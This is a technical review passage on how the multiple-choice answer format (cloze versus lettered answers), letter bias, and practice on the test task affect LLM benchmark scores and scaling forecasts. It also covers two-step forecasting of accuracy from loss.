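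Finished models can also have a partial ability to answer with letters. MPT-7b answers 29.3% of MMLU's 14,042 individual questions correctly with letters, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing but about 12 standard errors above it. Llama2-7B scores 70.6% with letters on ARC's easy set, which is far above chance but 13 points below its cloze score.

### Published scores and the better-format rule

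Published scores often appear without their format. Gu and colleagues collected results on ARC-Challenge from six sources, and two of these used 25 solved examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used cloze scoring, while Meta's documentation for Llama 3 used letters:

| Model | Cloze, 25 examples | Letters, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.1% | 53.7% |
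| Llama2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% |

Llama3-8B and Llama2-13B score about the same on the leaderboard but 11 points apart in Meta's results. In other papers, where the prompts included no solved examples, Llama2-13B scored 48.8% or 49.4%, so its published scores on this test span almost 19 points.

Anyone who fits a scaling curve to published scores could mistake a change of format for an effect of scale. On ARC-Challenge, developers tended to use cloze scoring while models were weak and change to letter scoring as models got stronger, so the fitted curve will be too steep.

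The OLMES rule of keeping the better of a model's two scores avoids this confusion. Evaluators can then compare a 1-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one on the same test, using the format that reveals more about each. The rule also helps when a weak model mostly picks one letter, such as B, whatever the question. The right answers are spread about equally across the letters, so such a model scores near chance when it answers with letters, and OLMES uses its cloze score instead.

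The rule works well for ranking finished models but puts a bend in a scaling curve where the letter scores overtake the cloze scores. The two Llama 2 models lie on either side of this point on ARC-Challenge:

| Scoring | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 52.6% | 67.3% | 14.7 |
| Cloze | 54.2% | 56.2% | 2.0 |
| Better of the two | 54.2% | 67.3% | 13.1 |

Under the rule of recording the better score, the scores up to Llama2-7B all come from the cloze format. Extending that curve predicts roughly the 56.2% that Llama2-13B scores in the cloze format, 11 points below the score recorded under the rule. Smoothing the earlier cloze results would not improve the forecast, because the steeper rise comes from letter scores, which the rule had discarded until then.

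Averaging over tests makes the bend harder to see but does not remove it. The rule assigns letter scoring to Llama2-7B on one of the ten tests and to Llama2-13B on four. The average score rises by 5.0 points from the 7B model to the 13B model, compared with 2.6 points when both use cloze scoring on every test.

Choosing the better score also adds a small upward bias near the point where the two formats' scores cross. If the formats are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 1.4 points, the higher score exceeds the true value by about 0.8 points on average. In practice the bias should be smaller, because both scores come from the same questions. To forecast the better score, it seems safer to extend the letter and cloze curves separately and take the higher forecast.

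### A test that needs no knowledge

A model with a low letter score on MMLU may lack the knowledge, the ability to use the answer format, or both. To separate the two, Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test called Colors, in which the prompt includes the answer. A typical item contains the statement that corn is yellow, the question of what colour corn is, and four lettered options (yellow, grey, blue and pink). The model only has to pick the letter beside the colour given in the prompt.

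The Colors test has 105 items, each with three solved examples before it. The wrong options are random picks from the other colours in the data. Every item appears four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time, so a model that always replies "A" scores exactly 25%. Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the test with the symbols Q, Z, R, X and with the numbers 1 to 4. Every model scored 100% when asked for the word instead of a symbol, so a low score on Colors suggests that a model has trouble with the answer format.

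Wiegreffe and colleagues compared models from the OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Many were perfect or nearly perfect on Colors but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag. Those models can bind symbols, so the researchers attribute their remaining errors to the difficulty of the tests. On this evidence, a fully trained model's mediocre MMLU score usually reflects something other than trouble with the format.

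Early in training, a model may not follow the answer format. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of the base model OLMo 0724 7B on Colors. The model was trained for about 652,000 steps, where a step is one update of its parameters after it processes a batch of text. Accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, even at checkpoints that still did poorly on harder tests. The model's letter scores on MMLU from before 80,000 steps would therefore have been almost useless for forecasting its later accuracy.

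A Colors score can also stand in for b in the formula at the start of this section. Since k is 1 when the prompt contains the answer,

b = (Colors accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

A small model's score of 26% on MMLU doesn't show whether it knows the answers if it also scores 25% on Colors, because it may be unable to use the answer letters. If it scores 100% on Colors, it can use the letters and probably doesn't know the MMLU answers. Colors is likely to overstate how well a model can use the letters on MMLU, because matching letters to long options may be harder than matching them to single colour words.

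Accuracy on Colors was already near its ceiling at 100,000 steps, but the model's preference for the right letter kept growing. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this with logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter led the others by a small amount, and only much longer training widened the gap until the right letter had most of the probability. Suppose the right letter's logit leads the other three by the same amount on every question:

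| Lead of the right letter | Its share of the four letters' probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% (guessing) |
| 0.1 | 27% | 100% |
| 1 | 48% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 100% |

A model can get a perfect score even if the right letter scores only slightly higher than the others, as long as it does so on every question. This can happen on Colors because the items are so alike that little else affects the letters' scores. On MMLU, the model's uncertainty about the answer varies from question to question and can outweigh a small lead. Even at the end of training, the right letter's lead was smaller and more variable on the harder tests than on Colors, including on questions that the model got right.

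This also affects the smoother metrics that researchers use in place of accuracy. On Colors, the probability the model assigns to the correct choice would keep rising long after accuracy had levelled off. Its curve would look more gradual than accuracy's, but most of the added detail would come after the model had learned to answer with letters, too late to help forecast when it would learn to do so.

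### Where the model chooses the letter

If symbol binding is a skill separate from subject knowledge, one might expect the same parts of a model to do it on every test. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for those parts in OLMo 0724 7B Instruct, a version of the model tuned to follow instructions.

The network processes a prompt in 32 layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the last token's final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's state separately.

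Activation patching tests which hidden states matter by moving them from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on a question whose right answer stands under A, and check that it favours A.
2. Run it on the same question with the right answer under B, check that it favours B, and store the last token's hidden state at every layer.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the last token's hidden state at one layer with the stored one.
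4. Record whether the model now favours B, then do the same for the next layer.

If the replacement changes the answer to B, the hidden state at that layer already contains the information about which letter to give. On Colors, replacements before layer 24 left the answer unchanged, but a replacement at layer 24 reversed it. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, with small contributions from the two layers before it. When the researchers patched smaller parts, they traced the effect at layer 24 to its attention heads, and to one head in particular.

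They also converted intermediate hidden states into letter scores, as if each layer were the last. The chosen letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads noticeably influenced the letters. The important layers were largely the same on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU, although the model's accuracy on them differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar patterns at other layers. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla, but only on MMLU.

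When the options were labeled with the unfamiliar symbols Q, Z, R and X, the OLMo model's intermediate states at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. The model seems to have learned the convention of labeling options A, B, C and D as well as a general ability to match symbols with content.

These results support the idea of a shared skill, but they come from a finished model and from questions it answered correctly. They don't show that the head in layer 24 took on its role between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, when accuracy on Colors rose.

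Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also examined earlier points in the prompt. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on ARC's easy set and on a version of Colors that replaces names like "corn" with "this object", so a model can't rely on remembered facts. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one property, here the correct option, from a hidden state.

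Wong and colleagues found that a probe could identify the right option from the models' middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer" appeared in the prompt. At the final tokens of the prompt, it could do so only from the late layers. They then shuffled the letters, left the options in their original order, and applied the same probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes identified only the right option's position in the list, and near the answer they identified only its new letter. The researchers conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and bind it to a letter later.

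Their patching experiments support the late step better than the early one. Replacing the part of the hidden state that the probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the last option but a strong effect at the prompt's final token. So the early signal is present, but it doesn't control the answer directly.

Another result fits the two-stage account less well. Wong and colleagues found a signal at the end of each option's line for whether that option was right. They moved the letters to other options, then copied the signal from the original prompt into the new one. In the Llama model, copying it to the option that now had the same letter restored 87% of the original letter's lost score, while copying it to the option with the same text restored none. A model that decided purely by content at this stage would be expected to show the opposite pattern. Wong and colleagues suggest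 that the signal may help later layers connect the chosen option with its letter.

A model that could choose the right option but not yet bind it to its letter would produce scores like Falcon-7B's, high in the cloze format and near chance with letters. Both of Wong and colleagues' models can do both, so the experiments don't show when binding develops. Running the same probes on checkpoints from early in training would test this directly. If the probes identified the right option after the last line while letter accuracy was still at chance, binding would have to be the missing step.

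### When letter answering appears in training

Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU's validation questions throughout its training. Letter accuracy stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while the cloze score was already higher. Letter accuracy then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed individual facts instead of a benchmark. They tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and asked for each fact in six ways:

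| Way of asking | Checkpoint at which it first worked |
|---|---|
| Completing a plain sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 steps |
| Choosing the right one of four options | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing the wrong one of two options | 868,000 steps |
| Judging a statement true or false | the later long-context stage of training |

The options had numbers instead of letters, so the multiple-choice row measures binding to numbers. "Worked" means that the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts. For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues took the probability of the correct answer's first token, averaged it over several wordings, and corrected it for guessing. The result had to exceed 0.6. With four options, this requires

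(p − 0.25) / 0.75 > 0.6, or p > 0.70

A model that gives the right number a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three less than 0.2 would have perfect accuracy but fail this criterion. The right letter's lead on Colors was small at first, so multiple-choice accuracy may have risen above chance some time before 99,000 steps.

The checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so 70,000, 85,000 and 99,000 are consecutive. Each ability could have appeared at any point since the previous checkpoint, so sentence completion preceded multiple choice by between 15,000 and 43,000 steps. The order is clear by this criterion, but the data can't show whether any of the abilities appeared suddenly.

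The same reservation applies to the rise on Colors. Accuracy was near chance at 80,000 steps and near 100% at 100,000, which fits either a steady climb or a sudden jump. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting, because going from 80,000 to 100,000 steps multiplies the training compute by only 1.25, and the models on a scaling plot usually differ by much larger factors. Even a steady climb would fall between two neighbouring points and look like a jump.

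Different OLMo models began to follow the answer format after similar amounts of training. OLMo-3-7B's 100 main checkpoints cover about 1.4 million steps and nearly 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.2 million tokens per step, so multiple choice first worked in this model at about 420 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion for answer letters in OLMo-7B-0424. If OLMo 0724 7B processed about as much text per step, its performance on Colors rose between 340 and 420 billion tokens.

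This is weak evidence for a general rule. All three models have 7 billion parameters and come from the same developer, whose training texts may well overlap. The original OLMo-7B was still near chance when answering with letters after more than 2 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 1B is barely above chance on MMLU even after 4 trillion, while StableLM2-1.6B, a model of similar size, reaches 40.4%. The amount of training text evidently isn't enough to predict when a model begins to follow the answer format, and its content probably matters a good deal.

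### Knowledge that depends on the question's form

The formula at the start of this section assumes that a model has a fixed stock of knowledge, k, which it can express with letters as soon as it learns to bind. Elhelo and colleagues tested a similar assumption, that a model that can already retrieve a fact in one form, and has learned to handle another form in general, can retrieve the fact in that second form too. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, OLMo-3-7B couldn't do so by the expected checkpoint. For a version with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

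About 72% of the facts tested became available in multiple-choice form on time, a higher share than for most other forms. But when a fact first became available in multiple-choice form, it became available in most other forms only 3% to 42% of the time. Elhelo and colleagues think this is because picking an answer from a list takes less knowledge of a fact than producing it. For instance, a model may reject three capitals that it associates with other countries without being able to name the right one.

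They found a similar separation inside fully trained models. For each combination of a fact and a form of question, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP units that the model needed only for that combination. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, disabling the set for one combination lowered accuracy on it by 29% to 89%, depending on the form. Accuracy on other facts, or on the same fact in other forms, fell by at most 8%. The separation was less clean for multiple choice than for open questions, so the different forms share some of what the model has learned.

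k is therefore not quite the same quantity in the two formats. Cloze scores can show that small models know more than their letter scores suggest, but they can't determine the level that letter accuracy will reach once binding works. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B-0424 and StableLM2-1.6B differ by 4 points in the cloze format but by 16 with letters.

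## Experiments that change the answer format or teach it

Elhelo and colleagues compared training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that the model could complete sentences with facts before it could answer multiple-choice questions about the same kind of facts. But a model's knowledge also grows between checkpoints, so timing alone can't show how much of a rise in accuracy is due to the format. Researchers can better isolate the format's effect by teaching it to models, or changing it, while keeping everything else the same.

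### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters the same practice at multiple-choice questions before comparing them. They did this to correct for "training on the test task", in which developers use what they know about benchmarks when they prepare training text. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 added instruction data to the training text, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. This differs from leakage because the training text need not contain the test questions themselves.

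These practices may explain why StableLM2-1.6B could answer with letters in Gu and colleagues' comparison when some larger models couldn't. They may also explain why OLMo-7B-0424 (also called OLMo 1.7) improved on its predecessor much more with letters than in the cloze format.

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023 and fitted

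accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point (on the log scale) where accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers.

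All the models were then trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions that accompany MMLU but come from the training sets of other benchmarks. Three passes through these questions total about 90 million tokens, or 0.03% of the 300 billion in a Pythia model's original training. Afterwards the newer models trailed the older ones by 0.5 points on MMLU, which was not statistically significant. The gap on GSM8K also shrank to half a point after training on maths problems. The older models gained much more from the added training, and some went from chance to well above it.

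Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap on purpose by giving copies of older models one pass through the practice questions. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU. After both groups received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points. In another check, a classifier that saw only a model's compute and MMLU accuracy could tell newer models from older ones 64.6% of the time. When the older models had been given practice, it could do so only 52.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

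### The same questions in the other format

Practice questions can teach facts as well as a format, so the vanishing gap doesn't by itself show which of the two the older models lacked. Recasting the tests helps to separate them. Evaluators usually score ARC's harder set and HellaSwag in the cloze format and MMLU with letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three both ways. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, whichever group was ahead:

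| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The gaps were statistically significant only in the "Letters" column, where the newer models were ahead. If their lead came from knowing more science or having memorised the test questions, they should have led in the cloze format too. HellaSwag is especially informative about the effect of practice. Its everyday scenes have little in common with exam questions, so the older models probably did not learn how such scenes end from the practice set.

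The format also changed the shape of the curves. In the cloze format, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag rose with compute without a long flat stretch. When the same models answered the same questions with letters, accuracy stayed near chance until somewhere between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and then rose sharply. The MMLU curve was also smoother in the cloze format. This is the most direct evidence that the format can cause a flat stretch followed by a jump, because the models and their knowledge were the same in both formats.

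### How far practice moves the take-off

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several stages of the additional training to see how the take-off point changed. At each stage, they re-estimated c and separately fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

| Practice questions seen | Compute at which accuracy leaves chance | R² of the straight line |
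|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.95 |

The take-off moved to a scale about 23 times smaller, roughly from that of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M. Without practice, every Pythia model scores about 25% on MMLU, so a forecaster with results from only this family would see no reason to expect further scaling to help. With practice, the family follows much the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

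Some steepness remains. After 64,000 practice questions, the fit still has a flat stretch below 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, but the formula assumes such a stretch, so the fit can't establish whether accuracy starts to rise above chance at a definite point. On GSM8K, the straight line reached an R² of only 0.86 after 320,000 practice problems. Without practice, scoring the letter format by the Brier score instead of accuracy did not remove the sharp rise on any of the three multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that emergent behaviour would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. In the published version, they wrote that it disappears gradually as models train on the task, which fits these results better.

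Practice also narrows the newer models' lead less when the test differs from the practice questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options per question, whereas most of the practice questions had four. With practice, the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points and stayed significant. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, leaving four, practice cut the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. They suggest that the models had practised answering with A to D but rarely with the later letters.

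The R² values measure how well a line fits all the older models, including the largest. They don't come from a backtest, so the forecasting error for a larger model is unknown.

### Moving probability onto the listed options

The cloze format avoids answer letters but is prone to what researchers call surface-form competition, in which different wordings of the same idea split the model's probability. Suppose a question asks what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, and the options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model might give "bathtub" a probability of 0.30, "bath" 0.20, "puddle" 0.10 and "whirlpool bath" 0.05. Most of its probability is on the right idea, but the evaluator compares only the two listed options and records the wrong answer, "puddle".

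Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when such competition can matter. If the listed options have a total probability of T, other wordings have at most 1 − T between them. They can't have changed the model's answer if

1 − T < P(most probable option) − P(second most probable option)

For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the weaker option would still rank second even if the remaining 0.15 all belonged to its synonyms. Cloze scoring almost never meets this condition. With one solved example in the prompt, the average T on MMLU was between 2.5% and 5% for all six models tested.

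The researchers raised T by showing the options in the prompt, either as a plain list, with the model still scored on the answer's text, or under letters. With letters and one solved example, T on MMLU was above 97% for every model. If surface-form competition had been the main thing holding accuracy down, accuracy should have risen as well. It did so for some models only:

| Model | MMLU, no options shown | MMLU, letters | CommonsenseQA, no options shown | CommonsenseQA, letters |
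|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9% | 27.3% | 57.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 38.5% | 41.2% | 63.5% | 48.3% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1% | 40.1% | 65.3% | 51.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 79.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, OPT 30B and curie fell from far above chance to about 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing among five options. The first three models are base models, and the last three are tuned to follow instructions. All date from 2023 or earlier. FLAN-T5's tuning data included CommonsenseQA, so its gain on MMLU is better evidence than its CommonsenseQA result.

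Some kinds of tuning don't seem to be enough. OpenAI is thought to have made davinci-instruct-beta from davinci, and the two score almost the same in every column. FLAN-T5's tuning, by contrast, used prompts that list the answer options, much like the test prompts. This pattern agrees with what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, although Wiegreffe and colleagues had no untuned counterpart of FLAN-T5 to compare it with.

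On CommonsenseQA, OPT 30B's accuracy dropped from 57.4% to 35.4% when the prompt listed the options without letters, and to 18.4% when it listed them with letters. More than half of the loss therefore occurred before the model had to connect an option with a letter, so symbol binding can't be the weaker models' whole difficulty. A weak model may be repeating whatever the prompt has just listed, with little regard to the question. Without solved examples, listing MMLU's options raised T from about 0 to 67% on average, even when the prompt left out the question. Adding the question raised T by only about 3 more points, but accuracy by about 12.

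Magnusson and colleagues used T to track progress within the cloze format, but across formats, a change in T gives almost no information about accuracy.

PMI, a correction for length and familiarity, was proposed as a remedy for surface-form competition. Its effect also depends on the format. It raised accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but it lowered FLAN-T5's accuracy from 54.3% to 38.3% on lettered MMLU questions with one solved example.

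### A preference for one letter

Some models favour a particular letter regardless of the question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this with a prompt that had no question and used the word "choice" for all four options. They averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orders of the labels. All five models they tested preferred A.

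To find out how much this affects MMLU scores, they made four versions of the test. In each version the correct answer never stands under one particular letter:

| Model | Ordinary MMLU | Correct answer never A | Never B, never C or never D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 32–34% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 35–42% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 45–51% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 59–63% |
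| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 57–63% |

GPT-2 answers A almost every time. Its 23.1% on ordinary MMLU is therefore about the share of questions whose answer is A, though it looks like the score of a random guesser. It scores about a third in each version where the correct answer is never B, never C or never D. Mistral has a similar tendency that is not apparent from its ordinary score, although it can answer some questions without relying on it. Moore and colleagues propose taking the lowest score across the four versions, one per letter, which is about 25% for a random guesser and 0% for a model that always gives the same letter. They tested models of up to about 10 billion parameters and gave them no solved examples, so the preference may be weaker under the usual five-example prompt.

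A model's preference for one answer letter can keep its accuracy flat while its knowledge grows. Suppose the correct option's content gives it a lead of ℓ in log-score over each distractor, and the model's preference for the letter A adds 1.5 to whichever option is labeled A. If the correct option is labeled A, its margin is ℓ + 1.5. Otherwise, its margin over the distractor labeled A is ℓ − 1.5. As ℓ grows from 0.5 to 1.4, the model is still right only when the answer is A, and accuracy stays at 25%. Just above 1.5, accuracy jumps to 100%. Real questions differ in ℓ, so the rise would be more gradual, but the size of the letter preference, which has nothing to do with the questions, would still determine where it happens.

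In this example, the average probability of the correct choice across the four letters rises from 0.33 to 0.50 while accuracy stays at 25%, so a smoother metric would show the progress. A model that can't bind options to letters shows no such improvement. The Brier score still rose sharply in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' letter-format tests, so letter preference alone probably doesn't explain the flat stretch there.

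Evaluators can detect a model's preference for certain letters by moving the correct answer from letter to letter, as the Colors test does, but this doesn't correct the answers that the preference affected. Moore and colleagues tried a different prompt, in which they inserted each letter in turn and compared the probability that the next word was "best". The preference became weaker in most of the models but did not disappear, and Llama 3's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 34.1%.

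### Which tests suit which format

Current models are good at answering with letters, but the better format still depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families in both formats without solved examples. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
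| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The tests on which letters do better consist of questions, some of which make sense only when the options are visible. In the other three, the model continues a text or fills a gap, which is close to what models do in training. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed the differences but often didn't close them. The cloze scores in the upper half are probably lower than they could be, because Lee and colleagues divided by the number of tokens throughout, and Gu and colleagues found that PMI works better on OpenBookQA.

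The same models, answering with letters, score 89.1% on one test and 34.4% on HellaSwag, so an inability to use letters can't explain the low HellaSwag score. Even if a forecaster had checked that a model could use letters, for instance with the Colors test, a flat accuracy curve for letter answers on a test like HellaSwag might still mislead them.

Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the format separately for each question. A classifier trained on their own judgements of which questions read like continuations lowered accuracy by 17 points on OpenBookQA and 8 on MMLU, compared with using the better format for the whole test. A classifier trained on the models' successes and failures raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 points on MMLU.

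These gains may be inflated, because the classifier's input included "the index of the answer". If this means the position of the correct option, the classifier could learn to choose the letter format whenever the correct option had a letter that the model favours. Qwen3 0.6B's score on WinoGrande, a two-option test, looks suspiciously high. It rose from about 53% in the model's better format to 81.2% with the classifier. If both formats were right about half the time, independently of each other, even a perfect choice between them would give only about 75%. Until someone repeats the experiment without that input, it seems safer to choose one format per test.

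### Separating the format's share of a jump

Together these experiments suggest a way to estimate how much of a jump belongs to the format. In this invented example, a forecaster measures two models on a four-option test in three ways:

| | Small model | Large model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, as trained | 26% | 58% | 32 points |
| Letters, after the same practice | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
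| Cloze | 34% | 44% | 10 points |

Practice removes 10 of the 32 points. Those 10 points are due to the format if the practice taught the models no facts, which the forecaster can check by scoring the models in the cloze format before and after practice. The remaining 22 points may not all be due to knowledge, because a larger model may also be better at comparing the options. The cloze row doesn't show that knowledge accounts for only 10 points, since cloze scoring gives the model no chance to compare the options.

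Cloze scoring removes the effect of the multiple-choice format and takes less compute than teaching models the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend it for knowledge tests when predictability at small scale matters. But a forecast based on cloze scores predicts only the cloze score, which for strong models such as Llama3-70B can be far below the commonly quoted score for choosing the correct letter. Cloze scoring is also less like ordinary use, in which people often give a model alternatives to weigh but hardly ever ask how probable a given string is.

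Practice on multiple-choice questions keeps the letter format and accuracy as the measure, but it requires suitable questions and additional training for every model in the fit. It lowered accuracy for Qwen 2 and four models of about 7 billion parameters until the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The scaling curve fitted after practice describes models that specialise in multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that base models generally undergo some adaptation before deployment, and that scaling laws for specialised models may be preferable for some purposes, including safety. Such laws are useful for estimating what a model could do after a determined user has trained it for a task. The score after practice is less relevant for an assistant that answers open questions.

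Whether the forecast also holds for a large model without practice depends on that model's training text. Practice added comparatively little to the newer models, so the curve for practised models should be close to the ordinary letter score of a large model that has seen many questions with options. The curve would be too high for a large model trained mostly on plain web text.

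## Forecasting accuracy through an intermediate loss

Scaling laws predict loss much better than accuracy, so many forecasters predict a loss first and then convert it to accuracy. Step 1 of this two-step forecast predicts the large model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. Step 2 predicts accuracy from that loss, using a curve fitted to smaller models. The intermediate loss can be the average loss on ordinary text or the benchmark loss, which covers only the benchmark's correct answers. Neither loss accounts for the distractors, so the success or failure of these forecasts also shows how much ignoring distractors harms a forecast.

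### From an average to a single benchmark

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They found that the average share of wrong answers on a set of tests fell smoothly as the loss on C4, a collection of web pages, went down. They described this with the formula

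error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the error stays close to ε, and it falls faster and faster as the loss decreases.

They fitted the formula to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to forecast a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table gives the difference between forecast and actual error rate as a percentage of the actual one:

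| Training text | Average over 17 tests | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

The forecasts are very good for the average but often useless for single tests. If a model's actual error rate on HellaSwag is 40%, a relative error of 82% means the forecast was about 7% or 73%. Single tests can deviate from a smooth curve in different directions, and their average then follows the curve more closely than any of them does.

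The choice of tests also helped. Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 on which some model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. The 0.05% error must be partly luck, because the error of the same forecast rose to 10.64% when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of step 2.

Meta applied the method to a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and a much larger model, Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta first trained models with up to 10^22 FLOP and fitted a linear relation between compute and benchmark loss. For step 2, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve from benchmark loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, some of which were trained with more compute. Llama 3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest run in step 1. The forecast was slightly below the model's actual accuracy.

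This is an impressive distance to extrapolate, but it is one result on one test. The Llama 2 models also had a different tokeniser and a different mixture of training text. Including them was risky because it assumed that the curve from loss to accuracy was the same for both generations.

### Sixteen small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues forecast accuracy on eight benchmarks separately for two OLMo 2 models. One target model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts use a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and training mixture. These have four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with one model of each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took 5.2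 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. All the forecasts are for the cloze format with five solved examples.

For step 1, Bhagia and colleagues borrowed the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with one term for parameters N and one for training tokens D, and fitted it to each test's benchmark loss. They averaged each ladder model's loss over its last five checkpoints to reduce noise. Step 2 uses an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

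accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k × (loss − L₀)))

The fitted a is negative, so accuracy falls as loss rises. Checkpoints from the middle of training lay on much the same curve as finished models, so the researchers could fit step 2 to about 1,400 points instead of 16. They discarded the first tenth of each run as too noisy.

They also added a point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 1, which no model had produced. The point is correct by definition, because the loss is 0 only if the model gives every correct answer a probability of 1. Without this point, the curve could level off at any accuracy above the best ladder model's. Adding it put the upper limit at 0.99 or 1.00 on all eight tests.

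### One MMLU prediction

For MMLU, the fitted formulas are

loss = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (loss − 0.62)))

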